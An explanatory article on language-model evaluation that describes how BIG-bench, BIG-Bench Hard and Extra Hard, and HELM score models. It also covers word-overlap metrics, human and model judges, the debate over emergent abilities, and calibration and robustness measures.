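# BIG-bench, HELM and the automatic judges used in language-model evaluation

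## What an evaluation framework does and why free-form answers are hard to score

An evaluation framework is software and a set of rules for running many language models through many tests under the same conditions and scoring the results. Two of the largest, both from 2022, are BIG-bench, a collection of tasks written by many contributors, and HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), from Stanford University. At that time, most test questions came with a stored correct answer that a short program could check. People now mostly ask language models for things like advice, explanations and drafts, which have no single correct form. Evaluators increasingly use other language models to grade the answers.

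### Prompts, examples and instructions

A language model takes a piece of text, the prompt, and returns more text. Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, often the most probable, adds it to the end of the prompt and repeats these steps until the answer is complete. As Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains, an evaluator can therefore get either the probabilities of particular continuations or finished text from a model.

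A model that has only learned to continue text will not reliably answer a question, because almost anything might follow a question on a web page. For years the usual remedy was fine-tuning, or further training on thousands of labelled examples of a single task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) showed that the examples could go into the prompt instead. In few-shot prompting, the prompt gives several solved examples (typically 10 to 100 in the paper's experiments) and then an unsolved one, which the model completes in the same pattern. The model itself does not change. One-shot prompting uses a single example, and zero-shot prompting uses only an instruction.

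Solved examples in a prompt show the model the form of the answer as well as the task. LAMBADA tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage. A plain prompt doesn't indicate that the passage ends after one more word, so the model assigns some probability to longer continuations. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 76.2% zero-shot and 86.4% when the prompt included solved fill-in-the-blank examples.

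Instruction tuning made most of this unnecessary for everyday use. It is further training, often with human feedback on the model's answers, that teaches a model to respond to requests directly. Testing practice changed slowly, and Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, dates the general switch to zero-shot prompts to early 2025. BIG-bench and the first version of HELM therefore belong to the few-shot period.

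### Benchmark, framework and leaderboard

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring the answers. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), for instance, is a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law.

A framework is the software that runs a benchmark. One of the most popular is the Language Model Evaluation Harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, by its developers Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), describes it as an "orchestration library" meant to run any benchmark on any model. They take no position on which benchmarks matter, whereas HELM's developers prescribe a selection.

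A leaderboard is a published ranking of models by their scores. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, built its Open LLM Leaderboard as a wrapper around the EleutherAI harness. By the company's count, the leaderboard evaluated more than 11,000 models before it was archived. A leaderboard can change its benchmarks and keep the same framework. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* gives two reasons for such a change. Models had reached baseline human scores on MMLU and other tests, and some newer models showed signs of contamination, which means that their training data included test material.

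Common conditions matter because developers otherwise choose different tests. The HELM team found that the published results for two prominent models, Google's T5 and a 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic, had no test dataset in common. Bommasani, Liang and Lee found in *Language Models are Changing AI* that earlier work had covered 17.9% of the possible pairings of a model with one of HELM's 16 core test settings. They raised this to 96.0% by running 30 models themselves.

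Two scores on the same benchmark may still not be comparable. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang (2024) describe a Google announcement that compared Gemini Ultra's MMLU score of 90.04%, obtained with an elaborate prompting method, with a GPT-4 score obtained with ordinary five-example prompting. With five-example prompting, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below the 86.4% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, still described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

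### One test item from storage to score

One MMLU item on US foreign policy has this question: "How did the 2008 financial crisis affect America's international reputation?" The stored record holds the question, four options and the letter of the correct one. In paraphrase, the options are:

- A. Fewer people abroad backed the American economic and political system
- B. Other countries resented Washington for overstating the problem
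- C. Obama's America gained backing as a world leader
- D. The dollar became less widely used around the world

The framework turns this record into a prompt. In HELM, the prompt begins with a line introducing multiple-choice questions about US foreign policy. Five solved questions from the same subject follow, then the new question with its lettered options, and finally the word "Answer:". The model generates a continuation. The item scores 1 if the continuation is "A" and 0 otherwise. The average over all items is the model's accuracy.

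Sometimes the model writes more than the letter. When Mai and Liang ran Claude 3, it replied in complete sentences despite the five examples, so they had to add "Answer with only a single letter" to its prompt. The alternative is to leave the prompt unchanged and use a search pattern to extract the letter from the reply.

The same record can be scored in other ways. MMLU's original code compares the probabilities of the four letters as the next token and takes the highest, without using any generated text. If the most probable token overall is an irrelevant word ("Zygote", in Hugging Face's illustration), but the correct answer "A" is more probable than "B", "C" or "D", the original code awards the point and HELM's does not. The EleutherAI harness, in its early 2023 version, compared the probabilities of the full options, letter and text together.

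Hugging Face ran all three on the same models. Guessing at random would give about 0.25.

| Model | HELM | Original code | Harness (early 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.637 | 0.636 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.583 | 0.584 | 0.457 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.571 | 0.558 | 0.527 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.256 | 0.262 | 0.333 |

Falcon-40B ranks third of these four under HELM and the original code, but first under the harness. The harness's maintainers have since changed their version to match the original. A single model's scores can differ much more. On ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, Biderman and colleagues measured GPT-NeoX-20B at 72.4% when they compared the probabilities of the answer texts, and at 26.5%, close to guessing, when the model had to pick a letter. Since the questions were the same, the lower score mostly reflects trouble with the letter format.

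### Scoring by rule

Exact match, the simplest rule, counts an answer as correct only if it is the same string as the stored one. It suits questions whose answer is a number, a name or a letter. But if the stored answer is "0.75", the program will mark "3/4" wrong unless someone has written a rule for that case. Lambert cites a survey in which formatting mismatches cut a model's score from 60% to near zero. Someone who sees only the score cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one in the wrong format, which is why Biderman and colleagues want evaluators to publish their extraction code and the models' outputs.

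Scoring by probability avoids extraction. Let x be the prompt and let y be one of the options, consisting of tokens y₁ to yₘ. The log-probability of the whole option is the sum over its tokens:

log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

The framework adds up the log-probabilities of each option's tokens and treats the option with the highest sum as the model's answer. Every extra token adds another negative number, so the plain sum favours short options. For example, a single-token option with probability 0.2 beats a three-token option whose tokens each have probability 0.5, because the longer option's total probability is only 0.125. Dividing each sum by the number of tokens reverses this result. On a few datasets, Brown and colleagues instead divided the option's probability after the question by its probability after a bare "Answer:", which removes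 the advantage of phrases that are common anyway.

This kind of scoring works well for weaker models that cannot yet produce a clean answer. But it needs access to the probabilities, which many companies do not provide through their APIs. Mai and Liang give this as their reason for scoring the generated letter. Probability scoring also measures only whether a model can pick out a good answer, while most users need the model to write one.

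For longer text, evaluators have relied on word overlap with a stored reference answer. The best-known measures are BLEU, from machine translation, and ROUGE, common for summaries. Suppose the reference is "The company cut its prices in March" and the answer is "The company raised its prices in March". Six of the seven words in each sentence match. ROUGE-1, which counts single words, therefore gives a precision of 6/7 (the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference) and a recall of 6/7 (the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer). The two are usually combined into F1, their harmonic mean, which is 0.86 here. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words; four of six match, for a score of 0.67. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, and also gives 0.86. All three scores are high even though the two sentences contradict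 each other.

### Answers with no single correct form

The opposite failure is more common with open-ended requests. In *HELM Instruct*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues consider a user who asks for a weekend activity. The stored reference recommends sport, and the model suggests dinner with friends. The reference might be "Play a game of tennis with your neighbours in the park", and the model's answer "Invite some friends over for dinner". The answer is good, but it shares no words with the reference, so every version of ROUGE gives it zero. "Play a game of tennis with your neighbours in the dark" would score 0.91. More references would help a little, but nobody can write down every reasonable way to spend a weekend. Zhang and colleagues also expect a low score from BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the two texts instead of their words.

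Sometimes the reference itself is poor. Bommasani and colleagues found that human raters scored the reference summaries in two standard news datasets lower than summaries that language models wrote from a few examples. Models fine-tuned on those datasets had learned to resemble the references, so they did well on ROUGE-L but worse with the human raters.

Biderman and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the Key Problem. There are many ways to express the same idea, and a fair scorer would have to recognise them all as equivalent, but the best automatic tools for doing so are "the very models we are seeking to evaluate". The weekend example is arguably harder still, because tennis and dinner are different ideas and both are acceptable.

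For a long time, evaluators could avoid the problem by choosing tasks with a small set of possible answers. GLUE and its harder successor SuperGLUE, both from around 2019, gathered separate datasets into collections designed for models fine-tuned on a known training set with fixed labels. After GPT-3, the EleutherAI harness brought many such datasets into one codebase and presented them to models as prompts. BIG-bench and HELM widened the range of tasks in 2022, and HELM also measured qualities besides accuracy. Then instruction tuning produced chat assistants, and people typically asked them questions like "How do you make a good campfire?", for which there is no fixed label.

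### People and models as graders

When there is no stored answer to compare against, a person can read each answer and score it on a fixed scale, which is called a human rating. For HELM Instruct, Zhang and colleagues had crowdworkers score answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness. One model's reply to the campfire question was only that the type of wood, the size of the fire and its location were important. With separate scales, raters can mark such a reply as easy to understand and harmless but unhelpful for lighting a fire. After the team had screened workers on a test set, two ratings of a single answer cost $0.76 plus fees on one of its two crowdwork platforms, or about $760 plus fees for a thousand answers. Answers to questions that need a specialist cost more to rate, and human raters also make factual mistakes.

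In a human pairwise comparison, a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Chatbot Arena collects such votes from internet users and turns them into a ranking. Choosing is easier than placing an answer on a scale, but the result is only relative. Zhang and colleagues point out that you can't tell from a model's Arena rating whether it makes things up 1% of the time or 50%. A single vote also combines judgments about several qualities. In their example, one answer about removing the smell from gym shoes is two sentences long and the other is a long list of steps. The choice between them depends on whether the reader wants detail or is in a hurry.

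The remaining method is to give the same job to a language model, called a judge, which is prompted to grade an answer or choose between two. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, both from 2023, made the method popular. The judge's prompt can be almost identical to what a human grader sees. HELM Instruct gave both the same text, although the human graders also received guidelines and graded examples. Judges are much cheaper than people and need no reference answer. According to Lambert, evaluators now also use them to extract answers from untidy output and to grade the long records of models working on a task for hours with software tools. But the Key Problem remains because the judge is still a language model, and its verdicts are only as good as its ability to recognise a good answer.

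## BIG-bench: a collection of tasks built by many contributors

BIG-bench began in 2021, when the organisers of a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, invited anyone to submit tasks for language models instead of research papers. According to the announcement, *Workshop on Enormous Language Models*, a task should measure something that its contributor considered uniquely human or particularly hard for such models. Teams at Google and OpenAI had promised to run the tasks on their own models, so contributors did not need the money to train one.

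Contributors submitted their tasks on GitHub, a public site for code. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for BIG-bench*, they had to document where their data came from, and each task then went through a review and a meta-review. *Toward Next-Gen Language Models* lists some of the ten criteria: a task should make sense to people, current models should not already solve it, and it should be "not solvable by memorizing the internet".

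Srivastava and colleagues presented BIG-bench in 2022 in *Beyond the Imitation Game*, whose title refers to Alan Turing's imitation game. Synced's *444 Authors From 132 Institutions Release BIG-bench* reports 204 tasks. In one, the model has to find the chess move that wins a game, and in another it has to name a film from a row of emojis. Other tasks include riddles in Kannada and a mock courtroom trial. The collection stayed open to new submissions, which is probably why later papers count slightly different totals.

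### JSON tasks and programmatic tasks

Most of the tasks are JSON tasks. JSON is a plain-text format that stores data in named fields, and a JSON task is a file of questions and answers with no code of its own. Hugging Face's copy of BIG-bench contains 167 of them. This is the first item of the emoji task in that copy:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| idx | 0 |
| inputs | "What movie does this emoji describe?", followed by emojis of a boy, a pair of glasses and a lightning bolt, and five film titles |
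| targets | harry potter |
| multiple_choice_targets | the same five titles as a list, with the correct one first |
| multiple_choice_scores | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The last two lists match item by item, so the first title gets 1 point and the others get 0. Both lists are empty for questions without options. As with MMLU, the framework can score either the probabilities the model assigns to the options or a written answer.

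A JSON item is one prompt and one answer. A programmatic task is a Python program that can call the model as often as it needs to, to generate text or to get the probability of a given text. The program can therefore use the model's reply to write the next prompt. In a game, for example, it could check that a move is legal, update the board and ask for another move. A mock trial also needs several turns, because each speech has to respond to the one before. A program can also create new arithmetic problems for every run, or apply a scoring rule that no standard metric covers. However, other people's software cannot simply load a programmatic task as data, and Hugging Face's copy of BIG-bench leaves these tasks out.

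Running more than 200 tasks is expensive, so the organisers also chose a subset of 24 JSON tasks, BIG-bench Lite, for quicker evaluations.

### A marker to keep test items out of training data

Companies train language models on text collected from the web, where anyone can download BIG-bench. AIOZ Network's *BIG-bench* notes that the task files therefore contain a canary string, which combines a fixed warning that the data should not appear in training corpora with a long identifier that should occur nowhere else. A developer can search a training set for the identifier and delete every document that contains it. People without access to the training set can look for the string in a model's output. If the model can continue the identifier from its first few characters, it has almost certainly trained on files that contained it.

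The reverse does not follow, because developers have to choose to run the search, and it finds only copies that still carry the string. Hugging Face's version of the emoji item has no field for the string, and a blog post discussing the same question would not include it either. systems-analysis.ru's *Big-Bench Hard*, a reference article on one of BIG-bench's successors, adds that the string cannot reveal paraphrased items.

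### How the scores fit on one scale

Every task has a preferred metric, which may be accuracy, exact match, ROUGE or one that the task's author wrote for it. Averaging the raw scores would be misleading even if they were all percentages, because 55% is barely better than guessing on yes-or-no questions but far better than guessing on five-digit sums.

BIG-bench therefore rescales each task's preferred metric before averaging. *Large Language Models Understand and Can be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023), which used 21 of the tasks, gives the two fixed points: 0 corresponds to random guessing and 100 to human experts. The calculation is:

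rescaled score = 100 × (raw score − score from guessing) / (expert score − score from guessing)

*Toward Next-Gen Language Models* reports that on the multiple-choice questions about Hindu mythology, guessing gives 25%, the best model scored around 76% and the best human scored 100%. Rescaling sets guessing to 0 and the best human to 100, so the model gets 100 × (76 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 68. The average human scored roughly 61%, which becomes 48. A model that answered 20% of the questions correctly would get about −7.

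Models sometimes score below zero. *OpenMoE* (2024) reports Lite results for several small models, including BIG-G, a family that Google trained for BIG-bench. The 8-billion-parameter BIG-G scored −34.78 on "known unknowns", which tests whether a model recognises that a question has no known answer. Each question has two options, so the model was right about 33% of the time. It scored within five points of zero on roughly half of the listed tasks.

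The scale makes scores easier to average across tasks, but people still have to decide what counts as expert performance and which metric to prefer. According to Synced, one of the project's findings was that "even programmatic measures of model capability can be highly subjective".

### People, model size and calibration

The organisers also gave the tasks to a team of human raters, who could search the internet. In the original results, no model of any size beat the best human on any task, although the best model beat the average human on some tasks.

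These baselines are rough because, according to systems-analysis.ru, raters saw only samples of the tasks and had limited time, some instructions were hard to follow, and the format or content of some tasks changed during the rating. The average rater's score is therefore not a good estimate of what a careful person can do, let alone a specialist.

Larger models generally scored higher, but the gains were modest. On multiple-choice tasks with three solved examples in the prompt, BIG-G averaged nearly 33% with a few million parameters and around 42% with more than a hundred billion. Calibration also improved with size. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 70% are correct. Such a model can still be wrong often, but its probabilities help show which answers are likely to be wrong.

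Srivastava and colleagues found that social bias often increased with model scale when the context was broad or ambiguous, but could decrease when the context was narrow and clear. The wording of the prompt could also affect the bias.

### Sudden improvement

On some tasks, scores rose steadily as models grew. On others, they stayed near zero across a wide range of sizes and then shot up. Srivastava and colleagues defined a measure for each pattern, which they named linearity and breakthroughness. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, give a formula from the BIG-bench paper for detecting jumps:

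score = ± (highest result − lowest result) / √(median of the squared differences between neighbouring model sizes)

The sign is positive if the best-scoring model is larger than the worst-scoring one. Suppose five models of increasing size score 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. The range is 40 and each step is 10, so the formula gives 4. If they score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 40 instead, the range is still 40 but the median step is 1, so the formula gives 40.

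Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Many people found this worrying because dangerous abilities could also appear without warning.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from the choice of metric. Their argument starts from the observation that a model's average loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, falls smoothly as the model grows. For a model with N parameters, they write this as:

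loss(N) = (N/c)^α, where c is positive and α is negative

p(N) = exp(−loss(N))

Here p is the probability of getting a single token right, which also rises smoothly. But suppose that an answer has k tokens and the metric is exact match. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is p multiplied by itself k times. The expected number of wrong tokens, by contrast, is only k × (1 − p). For an answer of five tokens:

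| Chance that each token is right | Expected wrong tokens | Chance that all five are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4 | 0.03% |
| 0.40 | 3 | 1% |
| 0.60 | 2 | 8% |
| 0.80 | 1 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 77% |

If the rows are models of increasing size, the second column shows steady progress, while the third suggests an ability that appears late. A small test exaggerates this effect, because with 100 questions the first model would almost always score zero and the second would get about one answer right. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false, but the curves it produces resemble the published ones.

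Multiple-choice scoring has a threshold. With two options, a model that raises the probability of the correct one from 0.45 to 0.55 goes from 0 points to 1. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct one, improves only from 0.30 to 0.20.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. For answers of four or five digits, accuracy jumped as the models got larger. When they instead counted how many tokens they would have to change, insert or delete to correct each answer, the same outputs improved smoothly. They then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance.

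Schaeffer and colleagues found that at most five of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics produced jumps. In a separate list of emergent abilities that Wei compiled by hand, more than 92% appeared under either multiple-choice scoring or exact match. Google's LaMDA models showed jumps on some multiple-choice tasks, but these disappeared under the Brier score. Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced jumps in image models, for example by counting a group of images as correct only if the model classified every image correctly.

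This is strong evidence about those particular curves, but it doesn't show that sudden improvement never happens, and the paper says so. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) repeated the test on MMLU and C-Eval with models saved at different points in training. It plotted results against training loss instead of model size, and used the Brier score and the probability of the correct answer alongside accuracy. All three stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain level and then improved, so using a smoother metric did not remove the turning point on these benchmarks.

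Another objection is that if some training runs learn a task and others don't, their average score can rise gradually even though no single model improved gradually. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), points to cases in which runs that differ only in their random starting values fall into two groups. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), which studies very small models, accepts the criticism of all-or-nothing metrics but still reports abrupt changes during training.

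The choice of metric also depends on what the score is for. Someone who needs a sum has little use for an answer with one wrong digit, so exact match measures what that person cares about, even if it is a poor tool for forecasting. Schaeffer and colleagues allow for this when they write that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes the continuing difficulty of forecasting multiple-choice scores to the way accuracy is computed from log-probabilities, since each step makes the result harder to predict. Whether a model gets a question right depends on the probabilities it assigns to the wrong options as well as the right one.

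Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, had more success when related results were available. They trained a small neural network on part of a set of 56,143 BIG-bench results. Its predictions explained 95% of the variance in the remaining results for ordinary tasks and 94% for tasks on Wei's list. But the training data usually included results for the same task with other models or other numbers of examples. When they held out whole tasks and whole model families together, the overall figure fell from 95% to 86%, and the network sometimes predicted jumps that did not happen.

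The dispute is still open, and in October 2026 *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) described the suddenness as contested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reasonably treats a claim of emergence as stronger if it survives changes of metric, prompt and selection of test items, and if there is evidence of a mechanism inside the model. Few of the original BIG-bench curves had been checked in all these ways.

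### BIG-Bench Hard and step-by-step prompting

When Suzgun and colleagues examined the results later in 2022, the best model had already outscored the average human rater on about 65% of the tasks. They wanted to know whether the remaining tasks were beyond language models or whether the models had failed because of the prompts.

BIG-Bench Hard, usually abbreviated to BBH, is a set of 23 tasks selected from 209 in BIG-bench. Dropping tasks with more than three subtasks left 187. Requiring at least 103 items (three for the prompt and 100 for the test), a human baseline, and scoring by multiple choice or exact match left 78. Removing every task on which a model had already beaten the average human rater left 36. A final read-through eliminated 13 that needed highly specialised knowledge, were ambiguous or did not suit the experiment.

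"Hard" therefore means hard for the models of 2022 with ordinary prompts. Some of the most difficult tasks, such as keeping track of a chess position, are not in the set.

BBH has 6,511 test items in 23 tasks. Two of the tasks come in three sizes, so there are 27 files, most with 250 items. Some later papers, such as *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026), describe BBH as 27 tasks. The standard overall score averages over the 23 tasks, not over the items.

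Suzgun and colleagues gave each model three solved examples per task in two versions. One version showed only the final answers. The other used chain-of-thought prompting, in which each example also contains the intermediate reasoning and the model writes out its own reasoning before it answers. Systems-analysis.ru gives the results for Codex, an OpenAI model:

| | Answers only | With reasoning |
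|---|---|---|
| Average over 23 tasks | 56.6% | 73.9% |
| 11 algorithmic tasks | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 12 language and knowledge tasks | 66.4% | 73.5% |
| Tasks above the average human rater | 5 | 17 |

The average human rater scored 67.7% and the best 94.4%. The largest gain from written reasoning, 60.4 percentage points, was on a task in which people repeatedly swap objects and the model has to work out who ends up with what. Writing helps there because the model can note who has what after each swap. Reasoning did not help with sarcasm, humorous misspellings of names or judgments about what caused an event.

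These results also bear on the argument about sudden improvement. On three tasks, including the one with swapped objects, larger models did no better than chance when they had to answer directly, but improved sharply when they could write out their reasoning. Small models gained little from reasoning or did worse. The metric was exact match throughout. A flat curve may therefore be due to the prompt as much as to the models.

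### Saturation and BIG-Bench Extra Hard

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. BBH was saturated within about two years, with several leading models scoring above 90% by 2024. At that level, small differences may come from a few ambiguous items or from how the software extracts answers. The items had also been public throughout, and many tasks had so few possible answers that guessing alone would score about 26% overall.

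*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), or BBEH, replaces each of the 23 tasks with a harder one that tests a similar skill. Its developers at Google revised every task until two of the company's models both scored below 70% on it. The original task on true-or-false expressions had items such as "(not True) or False". The developers first tried longer expressions, but a model could solve these by writing them as a line of Python and working out the result. They then replaced some of the values with sentences, such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", so that a model had to decide whether each sentence was true before it could do the logic.

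The new inputs are about six times as long on average, and one Gemini model's answers were about seven times as long. BBEH also changed the headline score to the harmonic mean of the task scores, after adding 1 to each to avoid dividing by zero. This score drops sharply if a model fails one task completely. A model with 40% on each of two tasks gets 41, while one with 80% and 0% gets only about 2, even though its ordinary average is the same.

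In early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini was the best model tested, at 44.8%. No model without special training for long reasoning exceeded 9.8%. DeepSeek's R1, which had such training, scored above 75% on three tasks but got only 6.8% overall because it scored zero on two others. Some of these very low scores came from answers that broke down into unusable text before reaching a conclusion. Several generations of models have appeared since then, so these figures do not describe current models.

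The pattern across tasks is more interesting than the totals. GPT-4o is a general-purpose OpenAI model from the same period:

| BBEH task | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|
| Counting objects in a long list | 6.5% | 90.0% |
| Finding meeting times in several calendars | 0.0% | 68.5% |
| Understanding causes | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| Recognising sarcasm | 38.5% | 24.0% |
| Choosing the funniest cartoon caption | 23.0% | 16.0% |

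Long reasoning helped most with formal problems, much as step-by-step prompts had on BBH. BBEH's difficulty, like BBH's, is relative to the models its developers used, and they acknowledge that this makes comparisons between those models and others less fair.

### Variety without a plan

An open call produces tasks that a small committee would be unlikely to think of. The contributors included specialists in linguistics, biology and many other fields, and their tasks test unusual abilities. Such tasks were useful in 2022, when nobody had a good list of what large models could or could not do.

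The drawback is that nobody decided what mix of tasks the collection should contain, so an average over BIG-bench is weighted by what people chose to submit. For instance, the benchmark covers more than a thousand written languages, but one language-identification task accounts for about a thousand of them, and most of the collection is in English. Ye and colleagues caution that tasks from researchers may not resemble what users ask of a model. HELM's developers instead started from a list of uses they wanted to cover.

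The popular subsets don't solve this problem. Ye and colleagues tested how well a new model's results on a few tasks could predict its results on all the others. BBH, which has 24 tasks in their data when subtasks are counted separately, did no better than 16 tasks chosen at random. They also searched for the most informative combination and found eight tasks that did as well as BBH. BBH wasn't meant for this purpose, and researchers studying difficult reasoning may still prefer it. But its score is a poor substitute for the full collection. In one case, predictions from BBH ranked a BIG-G model above a GPT-3 model that had done better on BIG-bench as a whole.

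## HELM: scenarios, adaptation and metrics

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) released HELM in November 2022. The team first listed what people might want from a language model, then looked for datasets to match. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) wanted to cover many uses, measure more than accuracy, test every model under the same conditions and be open about what was missing.

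### Scenario, adaptation and metric

A scenario is a use case that someone wants to test, such as answering questions about news articles in English. It consists of a task, a domain (what kind of text it is, who wrote it and when) and a language. In HELM's software, a scenario is a list of instances, some for training and the rest for testing. Each instance has a text input and a list of references, which are possible answers with labels such as "correct".

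Adaptation is the procedure that uses training instances to turn a general-purpose model into a system that can answer new instances. Fine-tuning would count as adaptation, but HELM uses only prompts. The software sends the model a prompt and some settings, and gets back a completion (the text the model adds) and the log-probabilities of the tokens. The software needs no access to the model's internals or training data.

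A metric is a rule that turns the completions and probabilities into a number.

BoolQ, one of HELM's datasets, consists of yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google, each paired with a Wikipedia passage. One passage describes Elmendorf Air Force Base, and the question is "Is there an air force base in anchorage alaska?" The passage and question are the input, and the reference is "Yes".

To adapt the model, the software puts up to five solved BoolQ questions from the training set before this one. (GPT-3's developers had used 32 for the same dataset, but some models in HELM could not take such long prompts.) Suppose the model outputs "yes" followed by a full stop. HELM scores BoolQ by quasi-exact match, which converts the text to lower case and removes spaces, punctuation and articles before comparing it with the reference, so the item scores 1. The same output would score 0 under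 plain exact match, which HELM uses for MMLU.

HELM uses the same solved examples for every question in a run. Liang and colleagues considered this more realistic than drawing new examples for each question, because someone who has only five solved examples must use those five. But the result then depends more on which examples are chosen, so they ran each evaluation three times with different examples.

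Since the parts are separate, researchers can change one and keep the others. For instance, they can test the same questions with another prompt format or apply a new metric to old completions. The team also added BIG-bench's tasks to HELM's code, so researchers can measure more than accuracy on them.

### Starting from a list of uses

To list the tasks, the team went through the subject areas of ACL 2022, a major conference on language processing, and wrote down the standard tasks in each. They dropped tasks that did not suit English text models, such as translation and image captioning, and tasks that ordinary users would not encounter directly, such as grammatical parsing. This left five tasks, and they added a sixth category for the many unusual ways people sort text, such as assigning a bank customer's message to one of 77 types of query.

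| Task | Core scenarios |
|---|---|
| Question answering | NaturalQuestions (with and without a source passage), NarrativeQA, QuAC, BoolQ, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, TruthfulQA, MMLU |
| Information retrieval | MS MARCO (two versions) |
| Summarisation | CNN/DailyMail, XSUM |
| Sentiment analysis | IMDB |
| Toxicity detection | CivilComments |
| Other classification | RAFT |

HELM has 42 scenarios. Sixteen are core scenarios, and the other 26 belong to seven targeted evaluations, which cover in more depth language, knowledge, reasoning, the reproduction of copyrighted text, disinformation, bias and toxicity.

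This top-down approach makes gaps visible because readers can compare the list of possible uses with the datasets chosen. A benchmark that is only a collection of datasets gives them no such list. Liang and colleagues report that HELM had no medical, financial, educational or customer-service texts, and that they could find hardly any datasets of writing by elderly people. They tested only English, though in several varieties. They call the omission of tasks that turn structured data into text an oversight.

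There are far too many combinations of task, domain and language to test them all. HELM tries to cover each of the three separately, and acknowledges that this could miss important combinations, such as detecting toxicity in text by members of marginalised groups.

The list of tasks also had gaps. It came from topics researchers already studied, so it left out uses such as writing advertising copy, even though companies were already selling tools for this. Liang and colleagues admit that nobody can list every task in advance, because new technology leads people to think of new ones. ChatGPT came out shortly after HELM, and conversation, which the team had left for separate work, became one of the main uses of language models.

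### How HELM computes its seven groups of metrics

The team chose the metrics in a similar way, collecting about thirty desirable qualities from the topics of AI conferences and keeping those that an outsider could measure from a model's inputs and outputs. Privacy, interpretability and security are missing because measuring them requires more access or more knowledge of the wider system. Their absence doesn't mean the team considered them less important.

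HELM has 16 core scenarios and seven groups of metrics, and it measures 98 of the 112 possible pairs. Eight of the missing pairs are bias and toxicity on four multiple-choice datasets, where the model writes no text to examine. The other six are calibration, robustness and fairness on the two summarisation datasets.

#### Accuracy

Accuracy in HELM means the standard measure of correctness for each dataset, such as exact match, F1 for word overlap in short answers, or ROUGE-2 for summaries. In one retrieval scenario, the model ranks web passages for a search query. It scores 1/3 if the first relevant passage is in third place, and 0 if there is none in the top ten.

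#### Calibration

HELM measures calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). The software sorts a model's answers by confidence, meaning the probability that the model gave to its chosen answer, and divides them into ten bins of equal size. For each bin, it compares the average confidence with the share of correct answers:

ECE = Σ (nᵢ / n) × |pᵢ − aᵢ|

Here n is the total number of answers, nᵢ the number in bin i, pᵢ their average confidence and aᵢ the share that are correct. An example with ten answers and only two bins:

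| Bin | Confidence | Average | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5 | 3 of 5 (0.6) | 0.1 |
| Upper | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.9 | 3 of 5 (0.6) | 0.3 |

Each bin holds half of the answers, so the error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.2. The model is slightly underconfident in the lower bin and very overconfident in the upper one. Without the absolute value, these would partly cancel and the error would be only 0.1. (One formula in the paper's appendix does leave out the absolute value, presumably by mistake, since the general definition includes it.)

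A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence is useful. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 and is right half the time has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence cannot help anyone decide which answers to check. HELM therefore also reports accuracy on the 10% of answers in which the model is most confident.

#### Robustness

For robustness, the software makes small changes to each input that should not affect the answer, such as typos or different capitalisation. The model gets credit only for its worst result across all versions, including the original:

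robustness = average over all items of the lowest score on any version of the item

If a model answers the Anchorage question correctly in its original form but fails when "force" becomes "froce", it scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for robustness. TNLG v2, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia, scored 72.6% for accuracy but 38.9% for robustness on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories.

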